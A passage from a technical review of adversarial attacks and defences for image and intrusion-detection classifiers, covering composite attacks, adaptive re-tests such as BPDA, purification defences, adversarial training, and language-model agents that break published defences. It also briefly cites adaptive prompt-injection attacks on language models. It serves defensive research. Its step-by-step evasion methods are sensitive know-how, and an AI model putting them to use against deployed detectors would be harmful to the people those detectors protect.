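In a composition, the attacker uses some rotation and some noise instead of choosing one. To keep the comparison fair, Tramèr and Boneh divided one budget between the two, so an attacker who uses a share β of the permitted rotation can use only a share 1 − β of the permitted noise.

For a linear classifier, dividing the budget between two kinds of noise does not strengthen the attack. Suppose a correct answer has a margin of 0.45, and each kind of noise at full strength lowers the score by 0.4. Half of each lowers it by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same as either one alone, so the answer does not change. Rotation is different because half a rotation can do more than half the damage. If half the permitted rotation lowers the score by 0.3, adding half the noise brings the total to 0.5, and the classifier makes an error that neither change could cause alone.

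Neural networks behaved roughly as this argument predicts. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on both kinds of change.

| Data and changes | Attacker chooses one kind | Attacker combines them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, two kinds of noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

So a defence can cover every kind of change separately and still be much weaker against a combination of them, a weakness that testing each kind in turn would not have revealed.

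Later composite attacks use more kinds of change. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) applies each change to the result of the previous one and can adjust the order during the attack. The related benchmark *CARBEN* (2022) includes changes in brightness, hue and saturation, which a camera's aperture or a lens filter could also cause. A network trained on such combinations classified 85.37% of unaltered images correctly, 70.33% after these semantic changes, 41.92% under AutoAttack and 21.70% under the full composite attack. Each change has its own limit, so the total change can be larger than when all the changes share one budget. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from this larger total rather than from the combination itself.

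The benchmark also shows how much a ranking of defences depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-50 trained only on noise had 28.94% accuracy, compared with 20.94% for a ResNet-50 trained on combinations. Under the full composite attack, the first network's accuracy was only 3.13%, while the second's was 11.65%.

### Which hybrids contain a generative model

Most of the successes described in this section did not involve a generative model. The table lists the main hybrids, including some from earlier sections that fit the same three forms.

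| Hybrid | Form | Role of a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Batch Attacks | Sequence | None with the search method NES; AutoZOOM uses an autoencoder |
| AutoAttack | Ensemble | None |
| Constrained Adaptive Attack | Ensemble | None |
| Noise with rotation | Composition | None |
| Pandey and colleagues' attack on tables | Sequence | A GAN-based network selects the features to attack |
| Unrestricted adversarial examples | Sequence | A GAN draws the image, and a gradient search chooses its noise |
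| Diffusion with queries to the target | Sequence, repeated at each step | A diffusion model keeps the image realistic |
| MalFox | Composition | A GAN chooses which disguises to combine |

The encoders that Kumar and colleagues evolved are a borderline case. They produce changes to a given record, as AdvGAN's generator does, but a genetic algorithm, rather than a discriminator, trains them. Lunga and Sreehari's experiment also worked in sequence, feeding the errors of three fraud detectors to CTGAN and SMOTE.

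In these hybrids, the generative model mainly makes the input realistic or narrows the search, and another method often finds the error. For example, query-based search contributed most to Chen and colleagues' diffusion attack, and He and colleagues' autoencoder attack on tabular data relies on gradients.

A generator could still be useful in an ensemble even if it is weaker than the other attacks. Against TabTransformer, the best GAN for tables succeeded on 60% of phishing addresses and MOEVA on 85%. If both rates refer to the same records, running both attacks would succeed on between 85% and 100% of them. For the patient data, with rates of 18% and 64%, the range is 64% to 82%. The exact result depends on the number of records on which only the GAN succeeds, which cannot be calculated from the two success rates.

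## Tests of published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually run the first tests themselves, mostly with existing attacks. Since 2017, other researchers have re-tested many published defences with adaptive attacks. They take a defence that did well against fixed attacks, obtain or rebuild its code, and work out why those attacks failed. Then they build an attack for that defence and measure the defended model's accuracy again, under the original paper's limit on changes to the input.

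A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defence that survives one attack may still fail against another. Most of the re-tests used images and gave the attacker white-box access. They therefore test the idea behind a defence under worst-case conditions, which a bank's fraud detector, for example, may never face.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. One of their targets was feature squeezing, which classifies an image three times: as it is, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. If the three outputs differ too much, the defence flags the image. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The detector had been 99.74% accurate against attackers who did not know about it, on a test set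 of half clean and half attacked images.

He and colleagues looked for changes that misled the classifier while keeping its three outputs similar, and found one for every image they tried. On MNIST digits, the average length of the change was 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an undefended classifier. Spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, 4.76 is a change of 0.17 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be easy to see. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the defence raised the average length from 0.214 to 0.601, but this is still only about 0.01 per pixel, which would not be easy to see.

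They also combined three independently designed detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attack only had to lower the highest of the three scores, and the average change to an image rose from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors' weaknesses overlapped, and images built to evade one also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

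In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they denied the attacker a useful gradient without removing the model's errors. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their published claims held up.

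A defence can obfuscate its gradient by including a step whose output changes in jumps, or by making random choices so that the gradient is different each time. It can also run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to nearly zero or becomes extremely large.

The fraud detector from the first section, with the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, illustrates the first of these. Suppose the bank adds a step g that rounds each feature to the nearest tenth. A fraudulent application with x = (0.62, 0.48) becomes (0.6, 0.5) and scores 0.3, so the detector flags it. A tiny change to either feature does not change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the application unchanged.

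Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), exploits the fact that rounding barely changes its input:

1. Run the real detector, including the rounding, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded features. Its signs are (−1, +1), as they were without the rounding.
2. Pretend that the rounding step returns its input unchanged, and use this gradient for the original features too.
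3. Move each original feature by a small amount, say 0.02, in the direction of its sign, and repeat.

The attacker replaces the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f alone, evaluated at g(x). After three steps the application is (0.56, 0.54), which still rounds to (0.6, 0.5), so the score is unchanged. The fourth step gives (0.54, 0.56), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6). The score drops to −0.2 and the application passes, although neither feature has changed by more than 0.08.

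The attacker uses this approximation only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that also replacing the hidden step when running the model made the attack far weaker or useless, because it then targeted a different model.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, worked much like the rounding. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Against defences that transform the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. This reduced the accuracy of one such defence to zero, although its designers had written that an attack on the full range of its random choices would be computationally impossible.

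Published results can give a reader reason to suspect hidden gradients before anyone builds a new attack. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and a white-box attack at least as well as a black-box one. Random guessing should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. A looser limit on changes to the input should raise the success rate, and with no limit the rate should reach 100%. If a published test breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons.

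### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

Researchers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. Many researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

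One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to destroy gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, which makes the output jump. The gradient is therefore correct only in an extremely small neighbourhood and can't be used to choose a direction beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps.

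Another defence detected attacks by adding random noise to an image and checking how much the class scores shifted. Images from standard attacks stand out because they are either unusually close to a decision boundary or unusually far from one. Tramèr and colleagues evaded the test by altering each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The paper proposing the defence had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Their attack reduced this to 17% or 10%, depending on the version, and to zero when they also accounted for the noise.

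The table gives the accuracy under attack for defences from the two studies.

| Defence | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30%. The encoding's designers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding defeated, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

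These results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, and they say that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit. The 2018 sample is closer to representative because it included every paper at one conference that met the criteria. Defences of language models show a similar gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that, for one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. However, they ran the adaptive attacks on a smaller and more vulnerable set of cases.

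### Cleaning inputs with a GAN

Defenders can use generative models too. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on ordinary images and used it to clean each input before classification. For an input x, the defence looks for the noise z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier the generated image G(z) in place of x. It finds z by gradient descent, with a fixed number of steps from several random starting points. The generator has only learned to produce ordinary images, so the closest one it can produce should lack the attacker's changes. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender does not have to know which attack to expect.

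A defence that replaces each input with the closest output its generator can produce removes only changes that the generator cannot reproduce. Suppose the generator can produce only pairs of equal numbers. If an attacker changes (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the defence restores (0.5, 0.5), but if the attacker changes it to (0.6, 0.6), the defence leaves the change in place.

In the original white-box tests on MNIST, the strongest attack made the most vulnerable classifier misclassify 30% of images and the most robust less than 5%. The attack could change an image by any amount, so it should have succeeded every time. Samangouei and colleagues had considered it an advantage that the repeated descent steps make gradient attacks difficult, but Athalye and colleagues saw this difficulty as a sign of obfuscated gradients.

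The first attack searched the generator's inputs for a z whose image was close to the original digit but misclassified, and it found one every time. The changes were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed without the defence. The idea behind the defence therefore fails, because the generator can produce these images and even a perfect cleaning step would leave them unchanged.

The actual program resisted this attack because its imperfect search often ends at a slightly different image, which may no longer fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the cleaning step as if it returned its input, and reduced accuracy to 55%. That remaining accuracy is weak evidence for the defence because it depends on how badly the program searches. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a similar defence that cleans images with a different kind of generative model, fell from a claimed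 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

Defense-GAN's weakness matters particularly for attacks that come from a generator. Song and colleagues' unrestricted digits, for example, are images that a GAN can produce. Bauer and Bindschaedler point out that generated adversarial examples may defeat this type of defence because they are not made by explicitly changing an existing image.

### Cleaning inputs with a diffusion model

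Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds noise to the image:

x_noisy = √α·x + √(1 − α)·n

Here n is random noise with standard deviation 1, and α sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The defender has to add enough noise to destroy the attacker's changes, but not so much that the content of the image is lost.

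Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases, but a moderate amount of noise does not necessarily erase an attack. With α = 0.96, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, far more than an attack's change of 0.03 per pixel. But the noise is random, while the attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in a coordinated pattern, so the attack measured along that pattern is still about eight times as large as the typical noise. Whether it disappears depends on the denoising steps.

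Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks. An attacker would normally have to store every denoising step to follow the gradient through them, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead computed the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which needs little memory but is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small. Against AutoAttack, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained models by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Its lead was up to 36 points against kinds of change those models had not trained on.

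Later attackers could not simply use BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that simple filters and JPEG compression return nearly the same image, so an attacker can get a good gradient by treating them as if they did nothing. A diffusion model noticeably changes even clean images, which makes this approximation inaccurate. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles that had defeated general-purpose attacks on diffusion-based defences: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use, and randomness.

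Better attacks substantially lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The original paper reported 71.29% accuracy under attack, but a re-test using the methods of *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gave 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival diffusion defence, reduced it to 45.83% with an attack that computed the full gradient, storing some steps and recalculating the others, and averaged over many random draws. Using more steps or draws did not make the attack more successful.

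DiffPure's accuracy on attacked images fell by about 25 points, far more than its original lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It still classified nearly half of those images correctly, unlike most of the defences from 2018 and 2020. The later figures cover only small pixel changes, so they do not measure how much of its larger lead against unfamiliar kinds of change remains.

### Agents that break defences

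In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because someone had to tune an attack to each defence. Two of them later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which gave language-model agents the code of published image defences and measured how many they could break without human help.

The benchmark contains 51 defences as researchers released them and 24 rewritten for a self-study course to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the classifier, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them. It writes and runs its own programs and returns altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on those images is less than half its accuracy on ordinary ones.

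| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns has more to do with messy code than with robustness. An earlier version of the paper broke the task into stages and counted how many of the 51 real defences an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each. The agent got 31 running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It made the one-step attack FGSM work on 13 and a multi-step attack work on 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, the agent never had a gradient to follow. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version did not have.

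A defence may therefore have survived only because it was hard to run. A defence that was broken may have been stronger in its original form, since Carlini and colleagues warn that some versions in the benchmark are simplified or badly configured. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly improved its success rate.

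The public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even Opus 4 dates from 2025. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones could probably exceed 37%. In *Claudini*, agents also devised new attacks on language models that outperformed existing ones.

In the 2025 tests, an agent's attempt to break one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Before such agents existed, a defence could last because no expert had made the effort to break it. Researchers rarely publish an attack on a single defence, since their peers do not consider it a contribution in itself, and most criminals lack the expertise. When an agent can make an attempt for a few dollars, researchers' lack of incentive and criminals' lack of expertise offer little protection.

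Agents could also adapt to changes other than retraining. MalGAN's generator learned to evade the detector again after every retraining, but the detector's features never changed. If the defender had changed them or added a new cleaning step, a person would have had to redesign the attack, which an agent could try to do instead. Defenders can use the same agents to test a detector before every release, and they have its code, which the attacker may lack. How much the attacker can see of the detector matters more as expertise becomes easier to obtain.

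### The argument against static defences

The case against relying on a static defence rests on four premises:

1. The detector makes some errors that an attacker could use.
2. The attacker can learn enough about the detector to find them.
3. The attacker can keep trying after a failure.
4. The detector stays the same long enough for the attacker to exploit what they find.

If all four premises hold, a good result against existing attacks is weak evidence of how a detector will do against an attack aimed at it. The re-tests strongly support this conclusion for image defences and white-box attackers. Two static defences kept some of their accuracy, adversarial training with 47% in the 2018 re-test and DiffPure with 46% in 2024, so the re-tests do not support the stronger claim that every static defence is useless. They also do not show that the premises hold for a detector that the attacker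 can reach only through a web form.

A defender can limit queries so that an attacker gets too few attempts to succeed, because the queries run on the defender's computers, where the defender can count them. This is different from assuming that the attacker has little computing power, which Athalye and colleagues consider meaningless because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The attack on k-winners-take-all computed two million gradients per image, and a bank would not answer that many queries about one loan.

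*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that most studies of multiple defences had assumed white-box access, and that a defence that fails under that assumption might still work against a weaker attacker. According to Tramèr and colleagues, attacks computed on a separate model typically succeed less than half the time, while attacks that query the target can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough, even when the target returns only its final label. A strict query limit therefore forces the attacker to use a weaker method, but it helps less against an attacker who can pick the easiest inputs and needs only a few successes, as in Suya and colleagues' experiments.

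A defender can also keep the defence secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may hide a model's parameters, but argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. One of the defences they broke, which rebuilds images from small patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it does so.

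In other cases, hiding the defence does not help. Athalye and colleagues examined a method that detects attacks by measuring how far an input lies from its neighbours inside the network. They ignored the detector and attacked only the underlying classifier, looking for images it would misclassify with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Because of the overlap between detectors that He, Wei and colleagues found in 2017, an attacker who guesses the wrong defence may still evade the right one. A static defence also cannot be made secret again after its details leak.

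A defender can also watch for probing, because many query-based attacks submit long series of nearly identical inputs, which honest customers have no reason to send. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study was so random that it misclassified 5–10% of ordinary images on any single try. At 5%, an attacker who resubmitted the same image 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one error, but a simple check for repeated inputs would stop this.

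Attackers can study and evade query monitoring, for example by spreading queries over many accounts. Monitoring also misses the training if the attacker trains a generator on a substitute model and submits only the finished records. It works best when the defender responds to what it finds by blocking accounts or replacing the model. The defence is then no longer static, so proposing monitoring as a solution accepts much of the argument against static defences.

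Adaptive attacks need errors they can exploit, and a certified defence comes with a proof that there are none within a stated limit. Within that limit, no attack can succeed, however many queries it uses. The 2018 study left out two defences for this reason. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) nevertheless describes adaptive attacks on certified defences, including the Shadow Attack. If the proof is correct, such an attack has to work outside the proof's limit or assumptions, as Song and colleagues' generated digits did.

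A certificate's value therefore depends on whether its limit covers what attackers do. Fraudsters who invent an application, for example, have no original record to stay close to. A monotonic malware classifier's guarantee fits its attackers better because it holds however many features they add to a program, though it does not cover attackers who remove features.

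## Experiments with defences trained on generated data

Defenders can train on generated data too. A network operator with records of a million harmless connections but only fifty database attacks can generate more such attacks. The operator can also generate attacks designed to deceive the detector, called adversarial examples, and train it on those. The two methods solve different problems, although papers often describe both as making a detector robust. More examples of a rare attack help a detector recognise that attack in its usual form, while adversarial examples prepare it for attacks altered to evade detection.

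### More examples of rare attacks

Menssouri and Amhoud (2025), in *A Conditional Tabular GAN-Enhanced Intrusion Detection System for Rare Attacks in IoT Networks*, used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public collection of network traffic in which two attacks on websites are very rare. SQL injection sends database commands through a web form, and cross-site scripting plants code in a page that other visitors load. They generated 1,000 extra records of these attacks with CTGAN, balanced the classes with SMOTE, removed records whose nearest neighbours mostly belonged to another class, and trained a neural network on the result. It identified 14 of the 16 SQL injections and 20 of the 24 scripting attacks in the test data.

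The test set had only 16 SQL injection records, so the true detection rate for that attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. CTGAN added little to the share of attacks caught. A network that gave rare classes more weight in training had an average recall of 94%, compared with 95% for the full system. Precision, the share of records assigned to a class that belong to it, rose more, from 67% to 80%. Part of this gain came from a change in the loss function, since precision was 75% with the ordinary loss.

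Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2026), in *Adversarial Red Teaming and Imbalance Correction in Heterogeneous NIDS*, trained a separate GAN for each type of traffic, because harmless traffic dominates the training of a shared one. For the rarest types, they used smaller networks, a stronger gradient penalty and added noise so that the critic would not memorise the few real records. To test the output, they trained detectors on synthetic records alone and ran them on real traffic. The table gives the best detector's macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes.

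| Data set | Trained on real traffic | Synthetic, original class sizes | Synthetic, equal class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.972 | 0.815 | 0.916 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.764 | 0.524 | 0.529 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 0.882 | 0.670 | 0.684 |

Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 10.1 percentage points, which is the difference between the two synthetic sets for CIC-IDS2017. Detectors trained on real traffic still performed better on all three data sets, by 5.7 to 23.5 points.

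Balancing raised F1 for botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017 from 0.24 to 0.77. The gain came from precision, which rose from 13% to 64%. The detector had already been catching these attacks, and its recall fell slightly, from 100% to 95.5%. Recall fell more for some other attacks, from 98% to 80% for distributed denial-of-service attacks and from 90% to 61% for shellcode, the rarest attack in UNSW-NB15.

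Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues also tested adding synthetic records to real ones, as a defender would in practice. Macro F1 rose by 1.0 to 4.8 points in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and data set, and fell by 0.7 points in the other. After correction for multiple comparisons, the improvement over training on the original data was not statistically significant.

Mu, Shi and Dogan (2026), in *GMA-SAWGAN-GP*, tested whether generated traffic also helps with attacks that a detector has never seen. They left one type of attack out of the training data at a time, then tested the detector on it. Averaged over three data sets, adding GAN-generated records improved the detection of these unknown attacks by 4.8% at a false alarm rate of 5%. This test is harder than recognising more examples of a known attack, but the attacks left out were ordinary recorded ones that nobody had chosen or altered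 to evade these detectors.

### Checks of synthetic quality

Menssouri and Amhoud checked their synthetic records only with two-dimensional plots, which can hide large differences between records with 78 features. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (Zarkadis and Douligeris, 2026) compared 11 generators on about 170,000 records of network traffic with 43 kinds of attack. The first check scored how well the synthetic data matched the real data in the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. The basic CTGAN scored 75.8%, and a version with a different mixture model for the numeric columns scored 98.9%. A small language model and a diffusion method based on decision trees both scored 99.9%.

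They then trained classifiers to tell synthetic records from real ones. If the two are indistinguishable, the area under the ROC curve should be 50%. For the better CTGAN, it was 51% with logistic regression and 64% with a random forest. For a CTGAN variant designed to protect privacy, it was 63% and 100% respectively. A more flexible classifier can therefore easily detect synthetic data that a simple one distinguishes poorly from real data.

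If nearly all the training examples of a rare attack are synthetic and share a flaw that real attacks lack, the detector can learn to recognise the flaw instead of the attack. Testing the detector on real attacks would reveal the problem, but only if enough of them are available.

Statistical similarity to real data is also a poor guide to how useful generated data will be. Of the three data sets Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues used, the synthetic version of UNSW-NB15 was closest to the real data, both column by column and on a measure that compares whole records. Yet detectors trained on it fell furthest short of those trained on real traffic. The classes in UNSW-NB15 overlap heavily, so a small error in a generated record may place it among records of another class.

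Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues also used their generators to attack detectors trained on real traffic. In one test, about 90% of the records were generated botnet traffic and the rest were harmless. A random forest's macro F1 fell from 0.995 to 0.087, mainly because it classified most of the botnet records as harmless. They interpret this failure as a structural weakness of detectors trained on unbalanced data.

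Another explanation is that the generated records were poor imitations. The forest recognised real botnet traffic almost perfectly, so it should have caught most of the generated records if they resembled that traffic. In a separate check, a classifier trained on real traffic correctly identified only 31 of 100 generated botnet records. The generators also had no feedback from the detectors, so the test does not measure how well the detectors resist evasion.

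### Rare attacks and altered attacks

*Dual-GAN Framework for Adversarial Robust Intrusion Detection Systems* (Abdulazeez, 2026) directly compares the two aims. Its baselines for a new defence include a neural network trained on the original NSL-KDD data and another trained on the same data plus GAN-generated records of rare attacks. The table shows how often each network detected the two rare kinds of attack in NSL-KDD, and its overall accuracy before and after three gradient-based attacks.

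| | Original data | With generated records |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access, detected | 42.3% | 67.4% |
| Raising privileges, detected | 28.7% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy on unaltered traffic | 81.2% | 86.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 52.3% | 56.4% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 48.7% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack | 45.2% | 49.3% |

The generated records greatly improved the detection of both rare attacks, but the second network was barely more robust to attack. PGD lowered its accuracy by 33.5 percentage points, compared with 32.5 for the first network. Its accuracy under attack was about four points higher because it had started about five points higher.

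A detection rate is an average over attacks as they usually occur, but an attacker can choose an unusual one. Suppose extra training data raise the detection rate for some attack from 50% to 90%. An attacker who sends one ordinary example now succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%. But if the attacker can test ten variants on a copy of the detector, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An attacker who can compute the detector's gradient can use it to search for a variant that passes, instead of relying on chance.

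### NAttack

A detector trained throughout on a GAN's output can still be easy to deceive. In *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier trained to detect Network intrusion*, Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020) used about six million security-alert records, each with 26 features. They trained a generator to produce artificial attack records that a discriminator would classify as harmless. The discriminator learned to label both real and generated attacks as attacks, and then served as the detector. They chose this design to get more examples of the rare class and because they expected the generated examples to protect the detector against simple adversarial attacks.

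The detector reached an F1 score of about 0.9 for attacks. Piplai and colleagues then altered 1,000 attack records with 500 FGSM steps of 0.00005, each following the gradient of the trained detector. The detector classified 96% of the altered records as harmless. The paper gives the largest possible change to a feature as 0.0025, but the 500 steps add up to 0.025, which is still only just over 1% of the feature range of −1 to 1.

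One explanation is the generator's design. Its first layer has only four neurons, so from any generated record it can vary the output in at most four independent directions, while the gradient attack can change a record in all 26. The detector therefore trained on a small part of the range of possible attacks, and the gradient attack on the finished detector could go outside that part. The generator also stopped changing when training ended, while the gradient attack targeted the final version of the detector.

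Piplai and colleagues did not attack a detector trained without the GAN, so the GAN may have given some protection that the 96% figure does not measure. They also did not check whether the altered records described events that could actually happen. The experiment does show that training against a generator did not make this detector robust to a white-box attacker.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

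Adversarial training deals with this weakness by attacking the current version of the model throughout training. Its objective is

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no feature of δ exceeds ε

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x an input with correct label y, δ the attacker's change and L the loss. The inner maximisation finds the change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. Training a GAN is also a min-max game, but over whether a record is real or generated rather than over its label. In the game described here, the attacker can choose any change within the limit.

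For the two-feature fraud detector from the first section, s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. With ε = 0.1, it lowers the score of any fraudulent application by 0.5. A fraudulent application that scores 0.3 therefore scores −0.2 in training, which counts as a missed fraud, and training adjusts the detector to catch it. One way to do this is to drop the constant −0.5. The application then scores 0.8 before the attack and 0.3 after it, so the detector flags it either way. But this change also causes a false alarm, because an honest application with x = (0.4, 0.5) now scores 0.2 instead of −0.3.

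The inner problem has no exact solution for a neural network, so training usually approximates one with several steps of PGD. With ten steps, each training example requires ten gradient calculations for the attack and one more to update the model, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. This training protects the model against the kinds of changes it used, but Tramèr and Boneh found that the protection may not extend to other kinds.

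Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much accuracy 186 robust image classifiers lose on unaltered images, comparing nearly all of them with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the models meant to resist changes of up to 8 in every pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, where the permitted change was half as large, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Only two of the robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

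### Generated images and the current leaders

Adversarial training benefits from more data, and diffusion models can supply it. Gowal and colleagues (2021), Wang and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) all added diffusion-generated images to the training of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The diffusion model produces new, non-adversarial pictures of cats or lorries, and the training procedure computes an attack on each one, as it does for real images. This method gets variety from the generator and attacks from the inner maximisation, whereas NAttack relied on a single GAN for both.

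The leaderboard RobustBench compares such models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the best of Gowal and colleagues' models at 66.1% on attacked images and 88.7% on ordinary ones. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists Wang and colleagues' model at 70.7% on attacked images. Both models have the same architecture, so the 4.6-point improvement does not come from a larger network. The leaderboard does not show how much of it came from the generated images rather than from other changes to the training.

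Sources from mid-2026 disagree about which model is currently the most robust on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first and Wang and colleagues' fifth. In Bunzel's later data, a model by Amini and colleagues with the same architecture as Bartoldson's ranks first. Its accuracy is 75.28% on attacked images and 93.6% on ordinary ones. The paper's ranking may come from an older copy of the leaderboard.

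Even the leading model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, although the attacks change each pixel by only about 3% of its range. It also misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, compared with 0.5% for the best classifier without adversarial training. By its own description, RobustBench is a standardised benchmark rather than an adaptive evaluation. It runs the same attacks on every model, so an attack designed for the leading model could lower its 75.28% accuracy on attacked images further.

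The generated images helped in a task with plenty of data for training the generator and a clear limit on the attacker. A company with fifty recorded attacks has much less data to train a generator on, and its attackers do not have to keep the change to each feature within a small ε.

### Training a detector against its own attack generator

Abdulazeez applied both aims to intrusion detection with two GANs. The first generates records of rare attacks. The second, much like AdvGAN, takes an attack record and produces a change of at most 0.1 per feature that should make the detector classify the record as harmless. The detector and the second generator then take turns training, so the generator keeps adapting to the detector until training ends.

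The table compares the result on NSL-KDD with a detector adversarially trained on FGSM examples. All figures are accuracies.

| Traffic | FGSM-trained detector | Dual-GAN detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.1% | 92.4% |
| Altered by a separately trained generator | 69.4% | 92.1% |
| Altered only in features an attacker controls | 72.8% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 71.5% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 68.2% | 79.8% |
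| Carlini–Wagner | 64.7% | 76.5% |

The dual-GAN detector did better in every row, but the main result, a loss of only 0.3 percentage points under attack, came from attacks by the kind of generator it had trained against. The other four attacks lowered its accuracy by 8 to 16 points. On CIC-IDS2017, even the generator's attack lowered its accuracy from 94.7% to 87.5%.

Some of the figures also conflict. When Abdulazeez tested each part of the framework separately, the complete version had an accuracy of 88.7% on unaltered NSL-KDD traffic, not the 92.4% reported elsewhere. The paper also reports that the framework's own generator evaded its detector more than 80% of the time, but that the detector missed only 10% of the attacks altered by a generator of the same design. The two rates could both be correct if the first describes a generator trained on the finished detector. In that case, an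 attacker who retrained the generator would defeat the defence most of the time.

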